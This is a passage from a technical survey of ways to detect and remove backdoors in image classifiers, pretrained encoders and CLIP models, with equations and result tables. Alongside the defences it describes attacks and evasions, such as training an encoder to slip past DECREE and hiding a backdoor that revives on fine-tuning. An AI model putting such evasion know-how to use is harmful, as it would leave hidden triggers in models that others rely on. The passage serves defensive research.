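The first term treats the pattern as fixed, and the second estimates how the pattern would respond to a change in the weights. The second term would be zero if the search for the pattern had reached an exact peak, where $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero, but in practice the search stops early. Each round of I-BAU starts from a blank pattern, takes a few steps to strengthen it, estimates the full gradient and updates the weights.

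In the main experiment, the team trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR10, with 10,000 of the 50,000 training images poisoned. The defender had a separate set of 5,000 clean images. Each table cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Trigger | No defence | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 84.94% / 98.28% | 83.42% / 8.76% | 83.35% / 12.30% |
| Blended image | 84.82% / 99.78% | 83.08% / 33.96% | 82.30% / 12.96% |
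| Smooth pattern | 85.34% / 99.24% | 83.72% / 46.88% | 83.46% / 18.30% |
| Watermark | 84.92% / 99.96% | 81.76% / 6.02% | 83.58% / 3.42% |
| White square, all-to-all | 86.38% / 85.02% | 85.38% / 82.88% | 80.34% / 10.46% |

On three further triggers, both methods reduced attack success to below 10%. I-BAU therefore has an advantage mainly when the attack lacks a compact trigger pattern or a single target class. It was also much faster, taking about 7 seconds to bring attack success below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. On traffic signs, where Neural Cleanse had to search 43 classes one by one, it took 1,865 seconds, while I-BAU took 8.

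With only 100 clean images, I-BAU reduced the watermark attack's success rate from 99.96% to 4.00%, though clean accuracy dropped from 84.92% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse left the attack's success rate at 99.92%.

I-BAU reduced clean accuracy more in later tests. In the BadNets runs of Xu and colleagues, it removed the backdoor every time but lowered clean accuracy by 3.85 points. On networks without a backdoor, it lowered accuracy by 5.70 points, the second-largest loss among the eight defences, after anti-backdoor learning.

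### When the trigger overlaps with the task

I-BAU finds a pattern that confuses the network, but that pattern may have little to do with the attacker's trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) work out what the training examples would need to look like for the network to forget the backdoor. Catastrophic forgetting is a network's tendency to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. It is normally a nuisance, but here the defender wants the network to forget the backdoor and nothing else.

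The analysis treats the network's history as three tasks in a row: the ordinary task, the backdoor and the unlearning. It calls unlearning complete if the repaired network gives the same outputs as a never-poisoned one, on clean and on triggered images. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights, $\theta_c$ the weights after the ordinary task and $\theta_b$ those after the backdoor. Under an approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights, the gradient on each unlearning example $x_u$ should satisfy

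$$\nabla_\theta f(x_u) \parallel (\theta_b-\theta_c), \qquad \nabla_\theta f(x_u) \perp (\theta_c-\theta_0)$$

The defender needs altered images that the backdoored network assigns to the target class but a clean network would still label correctly. Training on these images can reverse the weight changes that introduced the backdoor without disturbing what the network learned for its ordinary task. The defender has no clean network, so the proposed method, BI-BAU, estimates one as it goes. It alternates between finding patterns that produce such images and retraining the network on them, penalizing changes to weights that are important for classifying clean images.

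The two conditions conflict when the trigger and the target class share features. The conflict is mild in the road-sign network, because the sticker partly activates the speed-limit channel. Clean-label attacks such as SIG and Narcissus make it much worse. They add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so no label is wrong and the network learns the trigger as one more feature of that class.

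Zhu and his co-authors compared the methods on CIFAR10 with a ResNet-18. The defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training data. SAU is another unlearning method that trains against patterns it searches for. The figures for BI-BAU come from the version that isn't given the target class.

| Attack success after repair | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU | SAU | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.40% | 1.50% | 2.40% | 1.10% |
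| Blended | 0.00% | 46.40% | 8.00% | 0.20% |
| WaNet | 11.36% | 2.80% | 1.82% | 1.20% |
| Refool | 18.30% | 12.30% | 3.10% | 4.10% |
| SIG | 99.57% | 93.62% | 35.22% | 0.51% |
| Narcissus | 80.88% | 99.68% | 10.30% | 2.24% |
| Average of eight attacks | 28.06% | 33.77% | 9.96% | 1.41% |
| Average clean accuracy | 89.17% | 86.78% | 83.82% | 85.60% |

Average clean accuracy was 89.91% before any repair, so BI-BAU lowered it by 4.31 points. The largest losses were on SIG (10.5 points) and Narcissus (8.9 points), as the theory predicts. On Blended, Neural Cleanse did better than I-BAU, the reverse of what Zeng and colleagues found, so a defender can't assume that either ranking will hold for her own network.

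In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned networks on a small clean set plus images with the attacker's real trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. Across ten attacks, including both clean-label ones, attack success fell to an average of 0.44%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.32% to 87.35%. Training against a known trigger is thus largely a solved problem for these small classifiers, and the methods differ mainly in how well they imitate an unknown one. A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee a lasting repair, since brief retraining on a few poisoned images revived the backdoor in many of the repaired networks.

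### Filtering features without changing the weights

A defender who runs somebody else's network may be unable to retrain it. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and edits feature vectors before they reach the classifier's last layer.

The simplest edit would be to find the direction in which the trigger shifts the vectors and remove their component in that direction. Yu tested this under ideal conditions, using 5,000 images both with and without the real trigger. The edit reduced BadNets to 13.9% but left WaNet at 68.3%, Blended at 88.8% and SIG at 94.1%.

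The search did find the right direction, but it was almost parallel to the one that the last layer uses to recognise the target class. Removing it changes the label only if

$$m < \delta_t + \delta_o$$

where $m$ is the target class's lead over the next class, $\delta_t$ the drop in the target's score and $\delta_o$ the rise in the best other score. If the target leads by 9 points, and the edit lowers its score by 6 and raises the runner-up by 1, the target still wins.

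InstantForget therefore separates detection from correction. From 2,000 clean images, the defender computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the feature vectors. She then scores each new vector $h$ by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual it is given the normal spread in each direction:

$$(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

She sets the limit so that about 10% of clean images exceed it. When an image exceeds the limit, she replaces its vector with the average vector of clean images from all classes except the target.

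On CIFAR10 networks with four triggers, this lowered average attack success from 99.5% to 7.1%, though attack success with WaNet was still 27.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on the target class fell from 96.9% to 84.7%.

These figures overstate how well the method works. In the main setting, every flagged image gets the same replacement vector and therefore the same label. When Yu replaced the vectors of all images as a check, accuracy was 9.8%, about what giving every image the same label would score with ten classes. InstantForget therefore prevents the attacker's chosen label but cannot restore the correct one, as with the repaired heads that assigned every white square to a new class. The replacement vector also requires knowing the target class, and Yu chose the settings using triggered images.

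On two of eight network architectures, the filter caught only 27.2% and 10.1% of triggered images. An attacker can also evade the filter by training the network to keep the vectors of triggered images close to those of ordinary ones. The filter doesn't change the weights, so anyone who copies the network without the filter gets a working backdoor.

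## Unlearning a backdoor in an encoder

Unlearning methods for classifiers usually use cross-entropy, a training error that compares predicted class probabilities with a correct class. An encoder outputs a feature vector, so there are no class probabilities or correct class to compare. A provider could add a classification head to the encoder and unlearn through that, but this would tie the repair to one task's classes. The methods below instead compare feature vectors directly, usually by cosine similarity.

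Relabelling carries over to encoders fairly easily. The provider moves the vector of a triggered dog photo towards that of a clean dog photo, instead of giving the triggered photo the label "dog". Gradient ascent would mean moving the vector away from the target class, but the provider doesn't know the target, and the vector could end up anywhere. The two-number encoder from the first section outputs (3, 4) for a truck, (4, −3) for a dog and (4, 3) for a dog with the trigger. Moving the triggered dog's vector as far as possible from the truck's direction would point it along (−3, −4), which has a similarity of 0 to the clean dog's vector, so a head would not be especially likely to label it "dog".

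### Pulling one image towards another

For *Mudjacking*, Liu and colleagues adapted BAERASER, the method that combines gradient ascent with an L1 penalty. They replaced the cross-entropy error with the similarity between the client's misclassified image $x_b$ and her correctly classified reference image $x_r$. In simplified form, the provider minimises

$$-\cos\big(h'(x_b),\,h'(x_r)\big) + \lambda\sum_j |\theta_j-\theta_j^{0}|$$

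where $h'$ is the encoder under repair and $\theta^0$ holds its original weights. This version pulls the triggered image towards the right class, so it is closer to relabelling than to gradient ascent.

The test used the same BadEncoder backdoor and STL10 task as the head-only repairs.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46% | 99.82% | 0.10% |
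| Fine-tuning on the reported pair | 69.61% | 40.57% | 32.50% |
| Adapted unlearning | 70.02% | 34.57% | 32.12% |
| Mudjacking | 76.59% | 2.39% | 73.38% |

After the adapted unlearning, about a third of triggered images were still classified as the target class and another third as other wrong classes. Plain fine-tuning on the same two images did about as well, since it is the same method without the penalty.

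This is weak evidence against unlearning in general. BAERASER begins by recovering the trigger, so it can train on many triggered images. The adapted version skips that step and corrects a single image, and its objective doesn't cover other images that carry the trigger. Mudjacking had a recovered trigger and 50,000 clean images, so its advantage may come from this extra data as much as from a better way of unlearning. BAERASER's trigger search relies on labels, so the Mudjacking team couldn't reuse it directly. But they could have given the baseline the trigger that Mudjacking recovered, as they did for one of the head-only repairs.

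### Mudjacking's three losses

Mudjacking starts from the same pair of images. It also uses a set $D$ of clean, unlabelled images, to which it adds the reference image, and a trigger $\hat t$ recovered from the reported image. With $h$ as the original encoder, the three losses are

$$L_e = -\cos\big(h'(x_b),\,h'(x_r)\big)$$

$$L_l = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\cos\big(h(x),\,h'(x)\big)$$

$$L_g = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\cos\big(h'(x\oplus\hat t),\,h'(x)\big)$$

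and the provider minimises $L_e + \lambda_l L_l + \lambda_g L_g$, with both weights set to 1 by default.

The effectiveness loss $L_e$ corrects the vector of the reported image, and the locality loss $L_l$ keeps the vectors of clean images where they were. The generalizability loss $L_g$ trains the encoder to ignore the trigger by giving each image the same vector with and without it. The provider needs neither labels nor the target class for this, because the triggered version of each image only has to match that image's own clean vector.

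To see how the losses work together, suppose $D$ holds a dog photo with vector (4, −3) and a bird photo with vector (−3, 4). The dog photo is also the reference. The reported image is another dog photo with the trigger, and the backdoored encoder gives every triggered image the vector (4, 3). The table compares this encoder with three possible results of repairing it.

| Encoder | $L_e$ | $L_l$ | $L_g$ | Sum |
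|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | −0.28 | −1.00 | −0.14 | −1.42 |
| Only the reported image fixed | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.14 | −2.14 |
| Every image gets (4, −3) | −1.00 | −0.02 | −1.00 | −2.02 |
| Trigger ignored | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −3.00 |

In the first row, $L_g$ is −0.14 because the dog photo with the trigger has a similarity of 0.28 to its clean version, and the bird photo with the trigger has a similarity of 0 to its own. The trigger also has no effect on the output of the encoder in the third row, but only because that encoder gives the same output for every image. The locality loss rules out that solution.

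Liu and colleagues removed each loss in turn:

| Loss removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Triggered accuracy | Reported image correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.59% | 2.39% | 73.38% | Yes |
| Effectiveness | 76.70% | 2.65% | 72.97% | No |
| Locality | 48.50% | 7.10% | 45.61% | Yes |
| Generalizability | 76.70% | 26.49% | 50.57% | Yes |

Without the locality loss, the encoder did much worse on all images, but adding the trigger lowered accuracy by only about three points. This resembles the third row of the worked example, but is milder. Removing the effectiveness loss made almost no difference except on the reported image, so that loss matters to the client who complained but contributes little to removing the backdoor.

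The last row helps explain the gap between Mudjacking and the adapted BAERASER, because it shows Mudjacking without the trigger, which the adapted BAERASER doesn't use either. Triggered accuracy was 50.57% for this version, compared with 32.12% for the adapted BAERASER and 73.38% for the full Mudjacking method. By this rough measure, a little over half of Mudjacking's advantage in accuracy came from the recovered trigger, and most of the rest presumably came from training on clean images. The trigger accounts for about three quarters of the difference in attack success.

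*Mudjacking* also reports results for other image encoders and tasks.

| Attack and pre-training data | Task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy after | Triggered accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, CIFAR10 | House-number digits | 98.92% | 5.97% | 78.49% | 65.39% |
| BadEncoder, STL10 | CIFAR10 | 97.07% | 2.59% | 86.39% | 81.20% |
| BadEncoder, STL10 | House-number digits | 97.44% | 7.94% | 76.21% | 61.04% |
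| CorruptEncoder, 100 ImageNet classes | 100 other ImageNet classes | 94.32% | 1.57% | 61.76% | 57.64% |
| CorruptEncoder, 100 ImageNet classes | Pet breeds | 71.90% | 2.18% | 55.69% | 51.23% |

Triggered accuracy was within about five points of clean accuracy on the photo tasks, but 13 to 15 points below it on digits. The clean images used for these repairs were photos of animals and vehicles, so the encoder may not have learned to ignore the trigger as well on digits. In line with this, triggered accuracy on digits kept rising as the team added clean images, whereas on STL10 it levelled off once they amounted to about a tenth of the pre-training data. The trigger, a white square, may also cover part of some digits.

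The clean images can come from outside the pre-training data. With a CIFAR10 encoder and the STL10 task, attack success after repair was 2.39% with images from CIFAR10, 2.71% with STL10 and 2.44% with ImageNet. The images must be free of the trigger, because if a poisoned image got into $D$, the locality loss would train the encoder to keep that image's backdoored vector.

### Recovering the trigger from one report

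The generalizability loss needs a trigger, and the provider has only the reported image and the reference. Mudjacking looks for the part of the reported image that makes the two vectors differ:

1. Compute the dissimilarity of the two images, $1-\cos(h(x_b),h(x_r))$.
2. Cover one small region of the reported image and compute the dissimilarity again. The amount by which it falls is that region's score.
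3. Repeat this across the whole image, so that every pixel gets a score.
4. Split the pixels into two clusters by score with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treat the higher-scoring cluster as the trigger.

In the two-number example, the reported dog has the vector (4, 3) and the reference has (4, −3), so their dissimilarity is 0.72. Covering the white square returns the vector to (4, −3) and the dissimilarity to 0, so the square's score is 0.72. Covering a patch of grass might change the vector to (4, 2.9), which gives the patch a score of about 0.02. The clustering then separates the square from the rest.

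Other techniques for explaining a network's output could also provide the scores. When the team replaced occlusion with GradCam, which also recovered most of the square, attack success after repair was 3.42%. Two other techniques recovered only part of the square, but repair still removed most of the backdoor, leaving attack success at 11.88% and 13.56%.

K-means always returns two clusters, so the method finds a "trigger" even in an image that was misclassified for ordinary reasons. This seems to do little harm. When the team reported an image without a trigger, the repaired encoder classified it correctly, and clean accuracy was 76.29%. The provider therefore doesn't have to decide whether a report involves a backdoor before acting on it.

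Further reports of the same trigger can sharpen the recovered pattern. Attack success was 3.43% after the first repair, 2.25% after the second and 2.00% after the third. But clean accuracy also fell, from 76.51% after the first repair to 74.88% after the third, and triggered accuracy hardly changed. A provider who repaired the encoder after every report might lose more accuracy than she gained.

The client can also send the reference's feature vector instead of a second image. In one test, the provider adjusted a random image until its vector was similar to the one she sent. The repair worked almost as well, with 2.60% attack success and 72.11% triggered accuracy.

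### Triggers that one report doesn't reveal

Occlusion works when the trigger sits in one place. Liu and colleagues also tried a faint pattern over the whole image, which changed pixel values by at most 0.01. Covering any one region leaves most of this pattern intact, so occlusion doesn't single out any group of pixels.

| Repair of the whole-image trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Triggered accuracy |
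|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.17% | 83.14% | 4.10% |
| Mudjacking, recovered trigger | 75.40% | 59.82% | 18.43% |
| Mudjacking, exact trigger | 76.25% | 7.35% | 71.71% |

So the three losses can remove this backdoor too, but only if someone supplies the trigger. But knowing the trigger isn't always enough. *Patcher* (2026), a repair method for language models, reports that Mudjacking reduced attack success less than Patcher's training objective did, even when both had the trigger's exact location.

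The standard method adds the recovered trigger at the same place in every clean image. When the attacker put the square at random positions, attack success was still 41.43% after unlearning. A variant that also adds the recovered trigger at random positions reduced it to 3.50%, with 65.26% triggered accuracy. On a trigger with a fixed position, the variant had less than a point lower clean accuracy and about 1.5 points lower triggered accuracy than the standard method. A provider who doesn't know whether the trigger moves could reasonably use the variant from the start.

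An attacker can also plant several triggers. The team trained an encoder to respond to a blue square and a red square, then chose one of them at random for each test image. Repairing the encoder after a report of the blue square cut attack success from 97.31% to 38.42%. If the repair had left the red trigger untouched, the rate would have been nearer 50%, so it seems to have weakened both. A second repair, after a report of the red square, lowered the rate to 2.32%. In general, the provider needs one report per trigger, and a client must notice a successful attack before making each report.

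The method also assumes that clients are honest, and Liu and colleagues leave malicious reports to future work. A malicious client could report an image whose highest-scoring region is a real object or a warning symbol, and the provider would then train the encoder to ignore that object or symbol for everyone.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) draws triggers from a chosen distribution, so it doesn't have to recover one particular trigger. Like Mudjacking, it uses cosine similarity to align an input's internal features with and without a trigger. But it also trains on predictions and correct labels, so a provider with only an encoder would have to drop those parts of the training. The choice of distribution also matters, since training on many kinds of patch may do little against a faint pattern over the whole image.

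### Recovering a trigger without a report

Neural Cleanse searches class by class, but an encoder has no list of classes. Searching a classifier built on the encoder works only if that classifier includes the target class. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) showed this with an encoder whose target was the digit "one". Neural Cleanse gave the digit classifier an anomaly score of 2.18, above the detection threshold of 2, but classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs scored only 1.23 and 1.49.

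Their own method, DECREE, searches for a pattern that makes all images look alike to the encoder. It relies on the effect that a backdoor has on the similarity between different images:

| Average similarity of 1,024 images | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored encoder | 0.24 | 0.99 |

With $x\oplus(m,\Delta)$ for an image that has pattern $\Delta$ added through mask $m$, the search looks for the smallest mask that makes $N$ images nearly identical:

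$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\|m\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(h(x_p\oplus(m,\Delta)),\,h(x_q\oplus(m,\Delta))\big) > 0.99$$

A clean encoder also has such patterns, but they have to cover much more of the picture. DECREE flags an encoder if its pattern is smaller than about a tenth of the largest possible size.

DECREE missed three of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds, and the search also worked with images from outside the pre-training data. However, most of the backdoors were very strong. For attacks that used a target image, the evaluation included only encoders with at least 99% attack success.

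An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to represent triggered images less similarly. When Feng and colleagues tested this, the smallest pattern grew to 0.14 of the maximum, above the limit of 0.1, so DECREE missed the backdoor. Attack success fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They take this as evidence that evading DECREE weakens the attack, but an attack with that success rate is still dangerous. They acknowledge that DECREE may fail on triggers that cover the whole image and on weaker, stealthier attacks.

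Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-Cleanse*, aimed at those harder cases and also provided a repair. They replaced the missing classes with clusters:

1. Encode a set of unlabelled images and group their vectors with k-means. To choose the number of clusters, compare how well separated the groups are for different numbers, and average neighbouring scores to reduce noise.
2. For each cluster, search for patterns that move images from other clusters into it. One search keeps the pattern's area small, to find patches, and another keeps its overall strength low, to find faint patterns over the whole image.
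3. Flag any cluster whose pattern is unusually small or faint, using the same anomaly score as Neural Cleanse.
4. Unlearn the patterns found.

The repair keeps a frozen copy $h$ of the backdoored encoder and trains a second copy $h'$. It makes two altered versions of each clean image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and adds a recovered trigger to $x_2$ half the time. Training then minimises

$$-\cos\big(h(x_1),\,h'(\hat x_2)\big)$$

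where $\hat x_2$ is the second version, with or without the trigger. The half without it preserves the encoder's normal output, as Mudjacking's locality loss does, and the other half trains the encoder to ignore the trigger. The frozen copy never receives a triggered image in this step, so its backdoor does not affect the vectors that the second copy learns from.

Zheng and colleagues tested 600 backdoored and 600 clean encoders. The attacks were CTRL, which uses a frequency trigger, and SSL-Backdoor, which adds a visible patch to some pre-training images of the target class. The method missed about a quarter of the backdoored encoders, so a provider who repaired only flagged encoders would leave many backdoors in place. It also wrongly flagged about 12% of the clean encoders.

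Removal worked better than detection. Across both attacks, three pre-training methods and two datasets, attack success fell from 32–82% to below 2%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.9 points. After removal, attack success for an encoder backdoored on CIFAR10 also stayed low when the team built classifiers for other tasks on it. But many of the attacks were fairly weak even before removal, the tests didn't include BadEncoder, and *SSL-Cleanse* doesn't report triggered accuracy. The clustering also requires images of the target class, so if the provider's images include no trucks, there is no truck cluster to search for.

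Triggers that differ from image to image are even harder to deal with, because no single pattern represents them. *GhostEncoder* (2023), which presents such an attack, reports that SSL-Cleanse could not directly handle the attack's triggers and left clean accuracy at 24.05%.

### Good enough to detect, but not to repair

Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, found that DECREE's triggers were useful for detecting a backdoor, but that unlearning with them did not fully remove it. They attribute this to the quality of the triggers. DECREE looks for a trigger that makes the encoder's outputs similar across images, which guides the search less than a target label would, and it searches only once, while the encoder stays fixed. Any small pattern that works is enough for detection, but unlearning requires one that affects the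 encoder in the same way as the attacker's trigger. I-BAU addressed a similar problem in classifiers by searching again after every change to the weights.

Han and colleagues' alternative, MIMIC, trains a new encoder from random weights to reproduce the old encoder's features on clean images, using less than 5% of the clean data and no trigger. It sets how closely to copy each layer by estimating how much information the layer's output shares with the final feature vector. On clean images this amount rises from layer to layer, so MIMIC copies later layers more closely.

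On triggered images, the shared information stayed close to zero in every layer. The team treats this as a sign that normal features can be separated from the backdoor. A simpler explanation is that the backdoor gives all triggered images nearly the same vector, and a vector that barely varies can't share much information with anything. In either case, starting from random weights removes the backdoor only if the new encoder doesn't learn it from the clean images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, distillation sometimes passed the backdoor on.

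Every search for a trigger also assumes that the encoder currently responds to it. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that breaks this assumption by using unlearning against the defender. The attacker plants a backdoor, trains the encoder to suppress its response to the trigger, and releases the encoder. The backdoor becomes active again when a user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data for the intended kind of task. DECREE, MIMIC and four other general defences either failed to remove the backdoor reliably without a large loss of accuracy or failed after further fine-tuning.

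Most of the newer work on trigger recovery concerns CLIP. *InverTune* (2025) searches for the trigger directly in CLIP's feature space and claims to reconstruct patterns that cover the whole image. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* combines its repair with trigger recovery when the trigger is unknown.

### Isolating poisoned images when the encoder is already trained

Anti-backdoor learning unlearns the training images that the network learns fastest, so it doesn't need to recover the trigger. It could therefore suit someone who trains a head on labelled images she doesn't trust. Zhang and colleagues tested it on German traffic signs with a CIFAR10 encoder, training only the head. In the BadNets test, the encoder was clean and 20% of the target class's images carried the trigger. In the BadEncoder test, both the encoder and the labelled data contained the same backdoor. Each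 result in the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Images isolated | BadNets: poisoned among them | BadNets: result | BadEncoder: poisoned among them | BadEncoder: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 77.51% / 91.12% | – | 78.10% / 99.97% |
| 392 (1%) | 0 | 46.70% / 64.92% | 0 | 44.74% / 98.29% |
| 1,960 (5%) | 0 | 38.30% / 61.78% | 401 | 42.05% / 97.96% |
| 3,920 (10%) | 36 | 27.90% / 72.45% | 519 | 30.14% / 95.86% |
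| 5,881 (15%) | 147 | 17.50% / 83.70% | 520 | 17.51% / 0.00% |

At the smallest setting, all 392 isolated images in the BadNets test were clean. Unlearning them lowered clean accuracy by almost 31 points. Attack success also fell, from 91.12% to 64.92%. Since no poisoned images were unlearned, this drop most likely came from general damage to the head. When Li and colleagues trained whole networks on the same kind of traffic signs, the method lowered clean accuracy by less than two points on average.

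Learning speed separates poisoned images from clean ones only when the network is trained from scratch and has to learn what a stop sign looks like. A pre-trained encoder already provides useful features for ordinary signs, so the head learns the clean images quickly. The trigger has no special effect on a clean encoder. In Feng and colleagues' measurements, adding it to every image raised their average similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. A stop sign with a square on it therefore still has a vector much like that of other stop signs, and the head has to learn it as an exception. Zhang and colleagues' training curves are consistent with this, since the head learned BadNets images about as fast as clean ones and images with a blended trigger more slowly.

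A backdoored encoder restores some of the difference in learning speed, because it already places triggered images near the target class. The head learned these images faster than clean ones, but only in the first few epochs. This explains why the method found many more poisoned images in the BadEncoder test. But with 519 of them isolated, attack success was still 95.86%. It dropped to zero at the next setting, which isolated only one more poisoned image but almost 2,000 more clean ones. At that setting, the classifier was wrong more than 80% of the time.

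The team also tested causality-inspired backdoor defense, which depends on the same difference in speed. It trains one model for a few epochs, so that this model learns mainly the backdoor, and then trains a second model to share as little information with the first as possible. With a clean encoder and BadNets data, nine epochs of initial training lowered clean accuracy from 79.15% to 61.46%, and attack success was still 77.48%. With a DRUPE encoder, clean accuracy fell from 74.71% to 38.78% and attack success only from 99.30% to 92.78%.

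## Repairing image-text encoders such as CLIP

CLIP's text encoder makes parts of the repair easier. The defender can retrain the model without class labels, because an image's caption indicates roughly where its vector belongs. She can also check clean accuracy by zero-shot classification, without training a classification head. But the text encoder also helps the attacker, who can tie the trigger to a word such as "banana".

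### How captions carry a backdoor

CLIP trains on batches of captioned images. In a batch of $B$ pairs, let $u_n$ be the vector of image $n$ and $v_n$ the vector of its caption, both scaled to length 1. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_n\cdot v_n/T}}{\sum_k e^{u_n\cdot v_k/T}}+\log\frac{e^{u_n\cdot v_n/T}}{\sum_k e^{u_k\cdot v_n/T}}\right]$$

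The first term measures how much more similar each image is to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second term compares each caption with the images in the same way. The temperature $T$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose a dog photo has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to a caption about a banana. With $T = 0.1$, the fraction in the first term is $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, or 0.88, and training pushes it towards 1.

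An attacker adds training pairs in which a dog photo carries the trigger and the caption is "an image of a banana". The contrastive loss then pulls the embeddings of triggered photos towards the embedding of the banana caption, so a zero-shot classifier labels a triggered dog photo as a banana.

A defender with clean captioned images can continue ordinary training on them, add a loss meant to weaken the backdoor, push the whole model away from its current state, or reconstruct the trigger and unlearn it. These repairs need far fewer images than CLIP's original training did. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein) uses 250,000 image-text pairs, 1/1600 of the number used to train CLIP. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP instead protect a model while it trains from scratch on poisoned data, so they suit a provider better than someone who has downloaded a finished model.

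### CleanCLIP

As with classifiers, ordinary training on clean images gives the model little direct reason to drop its response to the trigger. CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2023, adds a second loss that trains each encoder on its own kind of data. It makes an altered version of every image and every caption, with vectors $\tilde u_n$ and $\tilde v_n$, and minimises $L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda L_{\text{self}}$, where

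$$L_{\text{self}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_n\cdot \tilde u_n/T}}{\sum_k e^{u_n\cdot \tilde u_k/T}}+\log\frac{e^{v_n\cdot \tilde v_n/T}}{\sum_k e^{v_n\cdot \tilde v_k/T}}\right]$$

The new loss trains the model so that each image resembles its own altered version more than the altered versions of other images, and it does the same for captions. The image alterations are strong distortions of colour and shape. The weight $\lambda$ is normally 1. Because the new loss compares images only with images and text only with text, it should weaken the false link between the trigger and the target word.

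*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* compares CleanCLIP with and without the second loss, keeping the other settings the same. The model was ViT-L/14, one of the larger versions of CLIP, and the defender had 100,000 clean pairs. The table gives attack success rates for zero-shot classification on ImageNet.

| Attack | Before repair | Ordinary training | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
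| BadNets (noise patch) | 99.93% | 58.04% | 1.38% |
| Blended (noise over the whole image) | 99.94% | 14.28% | 0.27% |
| WaNet (warping) | 99.80% | 37.74% | 0.07% |
| BadCLIP (optimised patch) | 99.97% | 93.31% | 73.63% |

The second loss made a large difference for the first three attacks, with little additional drop in accuracy. Both kinds of training lowered clean accuracy by about four to six percentage points, from just under 75%.

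### When pre-training already used the second loss

CleanCLIP's success depends on how the provider trained the model. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues trained CLIP-type models from scratch on poisoned sets of 3 million and 6 million captioned images (*Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, 2023). They trained some models with only the image-text loss and others with an additional self-supervised loss within images and within text. Several newer relatives of CLIP include this additional loss because it improves zero-shot accuracy.

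CleanCLIP could remove the backdoor from the models trained with the image-text loss alone. It could not do so for the other models without a large loss of accuracy, even after extensive tuning of its settings. The same difference appeared when the cleaning data still contained a few poisoned pairs.

The self-supervised loss in these experiments has the same form as CleanCLIP's $L_{\text{self}}$, which may explain the result. A model trained on both losses has already reached a low value of CleanCLIP's whole objective with the backdoor in place, so further training on that objective would change the weights little. Poisoned classifiers that already fitted the defender's clean images similarly resisted fine-tuning. Whatever the cause, anyone who downloads a model should find out which losses the provider used before relying on CleanCLIP.

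### A trigger designed to survive clean training

An attacker can also design the trigger to resist repair. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) optimised a patch so that triggered images already resembled the text and real images of the target class, banana, in CLIP's feature space. Planting the backdoor then needs only small changes to the weights, and later training on real banana images does little to separate the trigger from them.

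Other teams have since measured how well this attack survives, and their results vary widely. The BadCLIP team had reported that the attack still succeeded 89.6% of the time after CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues took the backdoored ResNet-50 model that the BadCLIP team had released, on which the attack worked 98.8% of the time, and reduced that to 40.1% with a retuned version of CleanCLIP, at almost the same clean accuracy. The 89.6% figure therefore overstated the attack's resistance, though even the retuned version was far from removing the backdoor.

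### Stripes, triangles and watermarks

CleanCLIP trains the image encoder to give an image the same vector before and after a generic distortion. *Mudjacking* does the same with a recovered trigger in place of the distortion. CleanCLIP should work best when the real trigger resembles one of its distortions.

Singh and colleagues tested this with structured triggers, replacing the random noise in BadNets and Blended with coloured stripes one pixel wide, faint triangles, or the word "Watermarked" in red across the picture. After CleanCLIP, attacks with faint stripes covering the whole image still succeeded 61.8% of the time. Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions cut that rate to 0.1%, but lowered the rate for the text trigger only from 42.4% to 34.6%, so a defender would have to guess the kind of trigger in advance.

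With a striped patch as the trigger, raising the second loss's weight $\lambda$ to as much as 1,000 left attack success roughly constant and reduced clean accuracy. A higher learning rate cut attack success from 62.3% to 16.8% and reduced clean accuracy by about three points. The team concludes that, against such triggers, CleanCLIP works only by moving the model's weights far from where they started.

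### Perturb and Recover

Their own method, Perturb and Recover (PAR), moves the model away from its poisoned state on purpose. Let $u_n^P$ be the vector that the original poisoned model gives image $n$. The average squared distance between new and old image vectors is

$$S_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\|u_n-u_n^P\|^2 = 2-\frac{2}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\cos(u_n,u_n^P)$$

and $S_{\text{text}}$ is the same for captions. The defender minimises

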